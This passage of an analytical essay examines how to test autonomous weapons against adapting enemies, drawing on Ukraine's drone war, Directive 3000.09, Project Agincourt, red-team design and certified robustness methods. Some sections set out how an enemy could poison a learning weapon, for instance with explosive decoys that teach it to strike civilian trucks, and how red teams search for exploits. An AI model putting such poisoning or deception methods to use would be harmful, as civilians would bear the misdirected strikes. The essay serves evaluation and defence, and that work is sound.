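The model's 90 percent error is plausible for a weapon that depends on one kind of signal. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Every shell depended on the same satellites, so jamming affected them all.

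The dates are clearer in a case from the winter of 2025–26, which the journalist David Axe describes for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Russian armoured vehicles began to advance under thick fog in October 2025, because most Ukrainian drones had ordinary daylight cameras. In early November they broke through around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the month. Ukraine's disadvantage therefore lasted about two months, though the cameras may not have been the only reason Russian gains fell.

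Estimates of the usual cycle vary. In the summer of 2025, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert whom Axe cites, put it at two weeks to three months. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* finds that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes a description of Ukrainian products moving from prototype to the front "within weeks". If an enemy found a new exploit every 20 days and repairs took two weeks to three months, the machine's average error would be between 38 and 74 percent.

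These intervals are a better guide to how fast armies adapt than to how many mistakes their weapons make. A jammed drone usually fails to arrive, and a drone that can't see through fog attacks nothing, so neither case shows how often a weapon would hit the wrong target. The estimates also time different kinds of change. Ukraine was experimenting with optical cables in 2022 but had difficulty producing them in quantity, while Russia began mass production only in November 2024. Measuring from the first prototype would give a cycle of years, while measuring a change of radio frequency might give one of hours.

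That contrast limits the defenders' argument about copying a repair. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control links that switch channels automatically and let units change frequencies themselves, which is close to the instant repair the defenders have in mind. But if a repair needs a thermal camera or ten kilometres of cable, someone has to deliver the equipment to each unit. Other countermeasures do not exploit a software flaw at all. Another instalment of GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* series reports that Ukraine's growing use of interceptor drones since January 2026 has blunted attacks by slow drones such as the Lancet, and better recognition software would not make those drones fast enough to escape.

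Soldiers in Ukraine have adapted too. Kostiuk and colleagues write that troops now move in groups of two or three because larger groups attract drones. Officers could order that change without new equipment, although it made it harder to mass troops for an attack.

### Weapons that keep learning

A weapon could shorten the repair by learning in the field. Most current systems are static, so they learn from fixed data and then stop. A continual-learning system keeps learning from what it encounters after deployment. If an enemy started covering his launchers with a new kind of tarpaulin, such a weapon might learn to recognise the covered launchers before any engineer had heard about the problem.

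But the enemy chooses much of what the weapon learns from. Ayeza Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, warns that camouflage and deception could distort what an adaptive weapon observes and create new weaknesses as it adjusts. On a test range, testers tell the software which answers were right. In battle, the software would need another way to check its answers. If it treated its own confident answers as correct, every successful deception would teach it to repeat the mistake. If it treated an explosion after a strike as proof that it had hit an ammunition truck, the enemy could teach it to attack civilian trucks by putting explosives in decoys that looked like them.

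Faster learning makes it easier for an enemy to teach a weapon something false. Suppose a weapon classifies vehicles using the last 1,000 it examined, and its behaviour changes only when a new pattern makes up 30 percent of them. It then needs 300 examples to adapt to a new disguise. A weapon that uses only the last 100 vehicles needs 30, so it adapts ten times as fast, but an enemy also needs to stage only 30 vehicles, instead of 300, to mislead it.

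Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* similarly argues that as software that helps commanders make decisions holds more data, it becomes more useful but also gives an enemy more to corrupt. Analysts can also reach bad conclusions without an enemy's interference. According to the same article, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to secret and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

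Areej has no example of a weapon that learns in combat. She cites a report from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones found and attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. She also mentions a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and apparently had no antenna for remote control. She takes both as signs that people are handing over parts of the decision to attack, but says none of the drones was adapting to data from the battlefield.

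If such weapons do appear, the certification that Heller relies on will become harder to apply. After a month of learning, a weapon will differ from the version the testers examined, so even 10,000 error-free trials of that version would not put an upper limit on the weapon's current error rate.

Weapons that learned separately would also become different from one another. One flaw would be less likely to disable them all, but testers would have to examine each weapon individually. If the weapons pooled what they learned, they would stay identical, and an enemy who corrupted the data from one could affect the whole fleet. An army could instead let the weapons collect data while engineers checked it and issued updates in batches. It would then know which version it was using, but would again have to wait for each repair.

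## Testing against an adapting enemy, and what a pass can prove

American policy already requires more than a range test. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The original 2012 version used "ensure" instead of "sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls the new wording softer in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive. The new wording is also more realistic, because no test can ensure how a weapon will perform against an enemy who hasn't acted yet, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive contains no figure itself, and makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible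 for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The directive's definition of failure includes decoys, jamming and spoofing, so a weapon that works perfectly until somebody deceives it has still failed. But the directive's main aim is to reduce "unintended engagements" (attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit) to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. It does not compare weapons with soldiers, so a weapon could satisfy the directive and still fail Heller's standard.

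The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. Scharre calls this rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. The rule depends on predicting countermeasures, which is difficult because an enemy will try to keep new ones secret.

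Before fielding, the officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and later changes need tests to check that they haven't damaged critical safety features. Both requirements are sensible, but they conflict because every day of testing delays the repair. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and an exploit the enemy has just found during a war will look like such a case.

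### The missing update

The directive may have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). No new text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued one and whether it kept the clause on adaptive adversaries.

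The memorandum's definitions of reliability and robustness give some reason for concern because neither mentions an opponent, although the memorandum elsewhere counts adversarial attacks among the causes of AI incidents. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which a range test can measure. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions, which would cover the dusty scenes that the machine in the earlier example misread. If the update relied on these definitions and dropped the old clause, a weapon could qualify by coping with bad weather, without being tested against an opponent.

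The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days (by 3 October), but the government may keep them secret. It asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Just Security wants the update to clarify which targets an operator can approve in advance. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the operator's approval still allows the swarm to hunt them one by one, even though the tanks have only moved and have not disguised themselves or fooled any software. A test with parked vehicles would not raise this problem.

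### Competitions, exercises and combat

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised that the Pentagon would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. A memo of 30 November set further deadlines, and those described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cover guidance to the forces, career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander.

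Performance in the field is better evidence than a vendor's video, but these three sources of it differ a great deal. A competition only ranks drones against one another, and the winner can still be as exploitable as the game allows, as the rock-paper-scissors tournament showed. An exercise at least tests the drones against people, and it comes close to a proper adversarial test if those people may improvise and have weeks to study the drones. If they only follow a script for an afternoon, the exercise is a range test with noisier results.

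Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy with strong reasons to defeat it. But combat records are confused, as the inflated claims for the German T-5 torpedo showed, and the weapon's mistakes harm civilians. Success in combat also gives the enemy more reason to attack the weapon. If finding an exploit costs $1 million, that is $20,000 per drone against a trial batch of 50, and the enemy may not bother. If the Pentagon then buys 50,000 because the trial went well, the cost falls to $20 per drone. The trial's good record would come from a period when the enemy had little reason to attack the software.

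Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

The tests may also lack independence. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office that runs the project handles technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. People who will deploy a weapon know what it has to do and don't want it to fail. But they also have a deadline, and they won't welcome a red team that finds an exploit in September 2027. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. The traditional check is the Pentagon's independent test office, which approves operational test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth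 ordered the office cut to about half its previous size, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader.

The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in an operational environment. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, an army won't learn that its test results no longer apply. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

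ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September in which Hegseth restricts repeated reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk", and they must reuse one another's test results for commanders who face the same threat. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November, so details may have changed. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is fair, because drones can kill soldiers during a review. The rule's effect depends heavily on whether officials count a new enemy tactic as a material change. If they count only changes to the weapon, an old test result could remain officially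 valid long after the enemy has learned to beat the weapon.

### How to attack both fairly

A sounder test would begin with a written threat model that everyone accepts before seeing any results. Otherwise the manufacturer can dismiss each successful trick as unrealistic, and a hostile tester can keep adding resources until the weapon fails. The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" leaves room for this argument. Planners tend to describe the last enemy they fought, so the red team should be able to propose additions to the model, as long as it states what resources the enemy would need for each.

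The testers also have to specify which software version and mode they are testing. Just Security points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, but that armies keep a person in control as a matter of policy. If the enemy jams the radio link, a commander may be tempted to let the weapon choose its own targets, and a test of the supervised mode would not show what happens when it does.

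The red team needs full access to the weapon, including its software. Researchers broke the 13 image defences by studying how each one worked, and a team without that access will waste most of its time working out things an enemy may already know. Manufacturers may refuse, citing trade secrets or the danger of leaks. Leaks are a real danger, since a list of working exploits is worth stealing, but the army can guard the list. The team also shouldn't depend on the manufacturer, or on the office buying the weapon, for its next contract. Its report should state how many people worked for how long, because a failure to find exploits means more after six months of work than after a weekend.

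Comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately also gives an estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 exploits, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's exploits, so it probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists together contain 16, leaving about four undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy exploits. If the lists barely overlap, many more exploits probably remain.

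Soldiers must face an attack designed for soldiers. Giving both red teams the same methods would be unfair, because some attacks on a machine, such as those that use the gradient of its loss function, can't be used on a person. The two attacks should represent the same enemy, with the same money and time, which he spends as he thinks best in each case. He might train a substitute network to beat the machine, and watch the sentries for a month to learn when they get tired.

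This is the hardest step to carry out. Soldiers who know they are being tested expect tricks, and they remember the ones they have seen, so the team needs new soldiers for each attempt. Both effects make soldiers look better than they are. Soldiers are also less frightened in a test than in battle, which adds to the bias if fear increases their mistakes, as it did in the police experiment. An army might reduce the bias by adding deceptions to ordinary exercises without warning anyone. Some bias would remain, so a narrow win for the soldiers should be treated as weak evidence that they are better than the weapon.

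The result should be a curve instead of a single score. The following invented figures show how often each side is wrong when the enemy uses the best trick the red team has found for a given sum:

| Red team's budget | Machine's error | Soldiers' error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% |
| $10,000 | 3% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $1 million | 55% | 29% |
| $10 million | 90% | 30% |

A commander facing a poor militia would choose the machine, and one facing a state would choose soldiers, at least if the enemy can use these tricks on most targets. A single average would hide this difference. The curve can mislead too, because each figure on it is only a minimum. A rich state may pay for the search and give the exploit to the militia, and a red team may have spent $10 million without finding an idea that would have worked for $10,000.

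The army should test the weapon again after every change. In the earlier model, an owner had to repair an exploit within about 2.6 days to keep the machine ahead of soldiers, and no red team can finish a serious search for new exploits in that time. The army could run every known exploit against the new software overnight and install it if it passes. That would catch old flaws that had returned, but it is still a static benchmark, and the repaired Go programs passed the equivalent test before new attackers beat them. The red team would therefore have to search for new exploits while the weapon is in use, perhaps on restricted missions.

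Finally, the report needs an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. If the threat model assumes that the enemy has no copy of the software, the result is no longer valid once an intact weapon lands on the enemy's side of the front. An army would be tempted to ignore this, because the weapon would look and perform as it did the day before.

### What a failed search rules out

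Suppose that a red team follows this procedure for 60 days and finds no exploit. How much does that prove? Imagine that a team of this kind finds exploits at random, at an average rate of *r* per day. The chance of finding none in *T* days is

e^(−*rT*)

For 60 days, this is 5 percent when *r* is 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that such a team would find at most one exploit every 20 days on average. This is the same rule of three that applied to clean trials on the range, but with days of searching instead of scenes.

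The result is less reassuring if the enemy assigns ten teams, because the bound then allows them to find an exploit as often as every two days. To have 95 percent confidence that the enemy has no more than a 10 percent chance of finding one, the army's testers must search for about 28 times as many team-days as the enemy does. Few armies could do that much testing against a serious opponent.

Access can make up much of the difference. If a tester who can read the software achieves in one day what an outsider achieves in 28, it is enough for the tester to search for as long as the enemy does. This is another reason to give the red team everything. A manufacturer who restricts access therefore reduces what a pass can prove.

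The calculation assumes that the army's testers and the enemy are equally good and that exploits turn up at a steady rate. In practice, a team may find nothing for a year, then have an idea that leads to five exploits in a week. The calculation also applies to soldiers. An army that finds no way to deceive its sentries in 60 days has learned just as little about what an enemy could do with ten teams.

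### Guarantees for small changes

For some systems, mathematicians can replace the search with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works even on large networks. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, with *p* above one half. Then no change *δ* to the original picture can alter the result of the vote as long as

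‖*δ*‖ < *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where ‖*δ*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of the vote can change only a little. In the worst case, it falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*), which equals one half at the limit. With noise of 0.25 and 98 percent of the vote, the limit is about 0.51. The computer estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

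On the ImageNet photographs, this method guaranteed the correct answer for 49 percent of the test pictures against any change smaller than 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised that to 71 percent by cleaning the noise from each copy before classifying it. No red team can push the share of correct answers below these figures with changes smaller than 0.5.

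But the limit is very small. A picture of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three of them by 1 each, a change of size 1.73, which is already over the limit. The guarantee covers faint changes spread over the whole picture, which an attacker with access to the computer could make, but an enemy hiding something under a tarpaulin has no reason to attempt.

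Other proofs cover changes that look more like physical ones. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against an attacker who can put anything inside one small square of the picture. The method classifies the picture repeatedly with different parts covered, so that at least one version hides the square completely. On ImageNet, it guaranteed the right answer for 62 percent of pictures when the square took up no more than 2 percent of the image. Other researchers have certified classifiers against rotation and changes of scale within set ranges.

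A square of that size could represent a pattern printed on the side of a lorry, but the pattern fills more of the image as a drone approaches. If it fills 2 percent at 100 metres, it fills 8 percent at 50. The guarantee would then hold at long range, where the pattern may be too blurred to matter, but not at close range, where the camera can resolve it. The guarantee also assumes a single square, so it would not cover two patterns, let alone a camouflage net over the whole vehicle.

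The percentages also depend on the test pictures. A guarantee for 62 percent of ImageNet is an average over ImageNet, and the share could be much lower for pictures of muddy launchers. Still, a computer can offer a kind of guarantee that a soldier can't, because it can classify 100,000 noisy copies of a picture.

### Whether such pictures must exist

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that under certain assumptions every possible classifier has adversarial inputs. Better training might one day remove these inputs altogether, but only if those assumptions don't hold.

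Their argument is about geometry in many dimensions. Treat each picture as a point on a sphere of radius 1, with one dimension for each of its *n* pixels. On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, almost the whole surface lies very close to any region that covers half of it. Now take a category, such as "launcher", to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere. The other answers cover at least half, so nearly every point, including nearly every point labelled "launcher", is close to one with a different label. If somebody draws a picture of a launcher at random, the probability that the classifier either misreads it or would misread another picture within distance *ε* is at least about

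1 − 0.63 · *V* · e^(−*nε*²/2)

*V* measures how tightly the launcher pictures cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the sphere and grows as they concentrate in a smaller region.

With 10,000 pixels and *V* equal to 1, a distance *ε* of 0.03 puts the probability above 99 percent. But launcher pictures aren't spread evenly over the sphere. Almost every point on it looks like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny part. If they filled only one part in 10^1,000, *V* would be at least 10^1,000, and the formula would guarantee nothing until *ε* reached about 0.68. That is not a small change, since two random points on the sphere are typically 1.57 apart.

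Nobody knows *V* for photographs of launchers, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a robust recognition system is possible. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how the size of a change is measured. They also found that more pixels do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool, because enlarging a picture also makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

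The proof holds however the classifier works, so it would apply equally to a soldier who sorts the same pictures. It therefore can't show that machines are worse than people. If people do resist every small change to a photograph, real photographs must be clustered so tightly that the theorem doesn't apply to them, and a machine could in principle resist those changes too.

### When physics limits the enemy

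The best case for a fixed test comes from tasks in which the enemy can't change much. A missile attacking a ship has to fly towards it, and flying slowly gives the ship more time to shoot the missile down. Radar can measure the missile's speed directly, and paint doesn't change that speed. If the enemy can choose only the missile's speed, height and direction of approach, and testers try 20 values of each, they can cover every combination in 8,000 trials. They couldn't do the same for a black-and-white picture with 10,000 pixels, which has 2^10,000 possible versions. For the missile, the worst result is the worst case over the tested combinations, provided the testers repeat each trial often enough and performance doesn't change abruptly between the values they chose.

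The same physics protects civilians, because an airliner can't approach a ship at twice the speed of sound ten metres above the waves. An enemy who wants the ship's gun to shoot down an airliner can't disguise it as such a missile without tampering with the radar or its signals. Soldiers are also a poor alternative here, because a missile flying at that speed arrives in under 40 seconds if it appears 25 kilometres away. If defenders of autonomous weapons limited their claim to guns like the Phalanx, a fixed test could support most of it.

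Directive 3000.09 partly follows this reasoning. It exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment. These weapons must still be tested. The 2023 version widened the exemption. Scharre notes that supervised weapons may now also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without senior review, even if the attacks are not sudden or massed. The physical argument is much weaker there, because an attacker approaching an uncrewed vessel in a small boat can easily look like a fisherman. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it would not cover the CAPTOR, which an enemy submarine could have tried to fool with a recording.

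Slow weapons also reduce the advantage, because a long-range attack drone that flies at 115 miles an hour moves much like a small private plane. In 2003 the Patriot's software misidentified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, even though the enemy had done nothing to deceive it. Physical differences distinguish missiles from aircraft only when the testers, and later the crews, set the boundary where the two differ.

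Physics may even favour the enemy in space, where there is no air resistance and a light balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead. Inside the atmosphere, air slows the balloon more and separates the two. In *Countermeasures* (2000), Sessler and colleagues argued that an attacker could hide a nuclear warhead in one metal-coated balloon and release many empty ones beside it. The defender might see every object clearly and still not know which to hit. A fixed test with two or three easily recognised decoys would be very weak evidence of how a defence would perform against such an attack.

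Unplanned changes can matter too. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles that it had lengthened to increase their range, and they broke up as they fell. Theodore Postol, a physicist who studied the Patriot's performance in that war, argued that the debris and spiralling motion made the warheads very hard to hit. Iraq apparently did not intend this effect. A table of possible speeds and directions would not have included spiralling missiles.

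The enemy can also send more missiles. If a ship can engage 20 at once and 30 arrive, ten get through even if the software makes no mistakes. This is one countermeasure a fixed test handles well, because testers only need to add missiles until the defence fails.

### Whether anyone could pass

One objection is that no weapon or soldier would pass, since every weapon has a weakness and soldiers have always fallen for decoys. An army that refused to use anything exploitable would be unable to fight.

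A machine with exploits can still pass a comparison, because it only needs to do better than the alternative against the same enemy, and both may have plenty of flaws. This answers the objection, but the objection also raises a problem about what to compare. An artillery shell can't recognise anything and will hit whatever is at the coordinates. Nobody calls it unreliable for this, because people judge the gun together with its crew and observers.

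Nathan Wood's *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* usefully proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using traditional ones. In an adversarial test, the red team would face two units. One has autonomous weapons, which it can switch off, and officers who decide where to send them. The other has rifles, artillery and its usual drones.

The result could be very different from that of a test of the software alone. The deception makes the machine wrong 90 percent of the time and soldiers 30 percent. If the unit notices the problem after 10 engagements and relies on its soldiers for the next 90, it makes 9 + 27 = 36 mistakes in 100 engagements. The unit without the machine makes 30, so the gap is 6 percentage points instead of 60. If the unit notices only after 50 engagements, it makes 60 mistakes, so the test measures how quickly the officers notice as much as how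 good the software is. The test also penalises weapons that nobody can recall after launch, which is reasonable.

Testing whole units is slow and expensive. An army might manage ten such trials, and ten trials without a disaster are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a disaster rate of up to 26 percent. A good crew could also make up for a bad weapon's flaws during the trials, and the weapon would then go to a worse crew. It would make sense to combine unit trials with tests of the software alone. The red team could try millions of inputs on the software to find exploits, then use the best ones against a few complete units to see how much damage they do.

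Part of the objection still holds. If the army can't afford these tests, or if the results are too close to show which is better, Heller's rule on the burden of proof keeps the soldiers in place, although nobody has shown that they are better. Civilians whom the machine would have spared then die for lack of evidence. Fielding the machine anyway could kill others, and because all its copies share the same flaw, it could kill many of them on the same day. That risk justifies some caution about a large first purchase, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a small one with strict limits.

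A pass could include these limits. For example, an army might approve one software version to defend ships far from civilian air routes. The approval would be based on a test in which crews using that version made fewer mistakes than crews using the existing guns, against a red team that had full access and $1 million for six months. It would lapse after a year, or sooner if the enemy captured a working copy.
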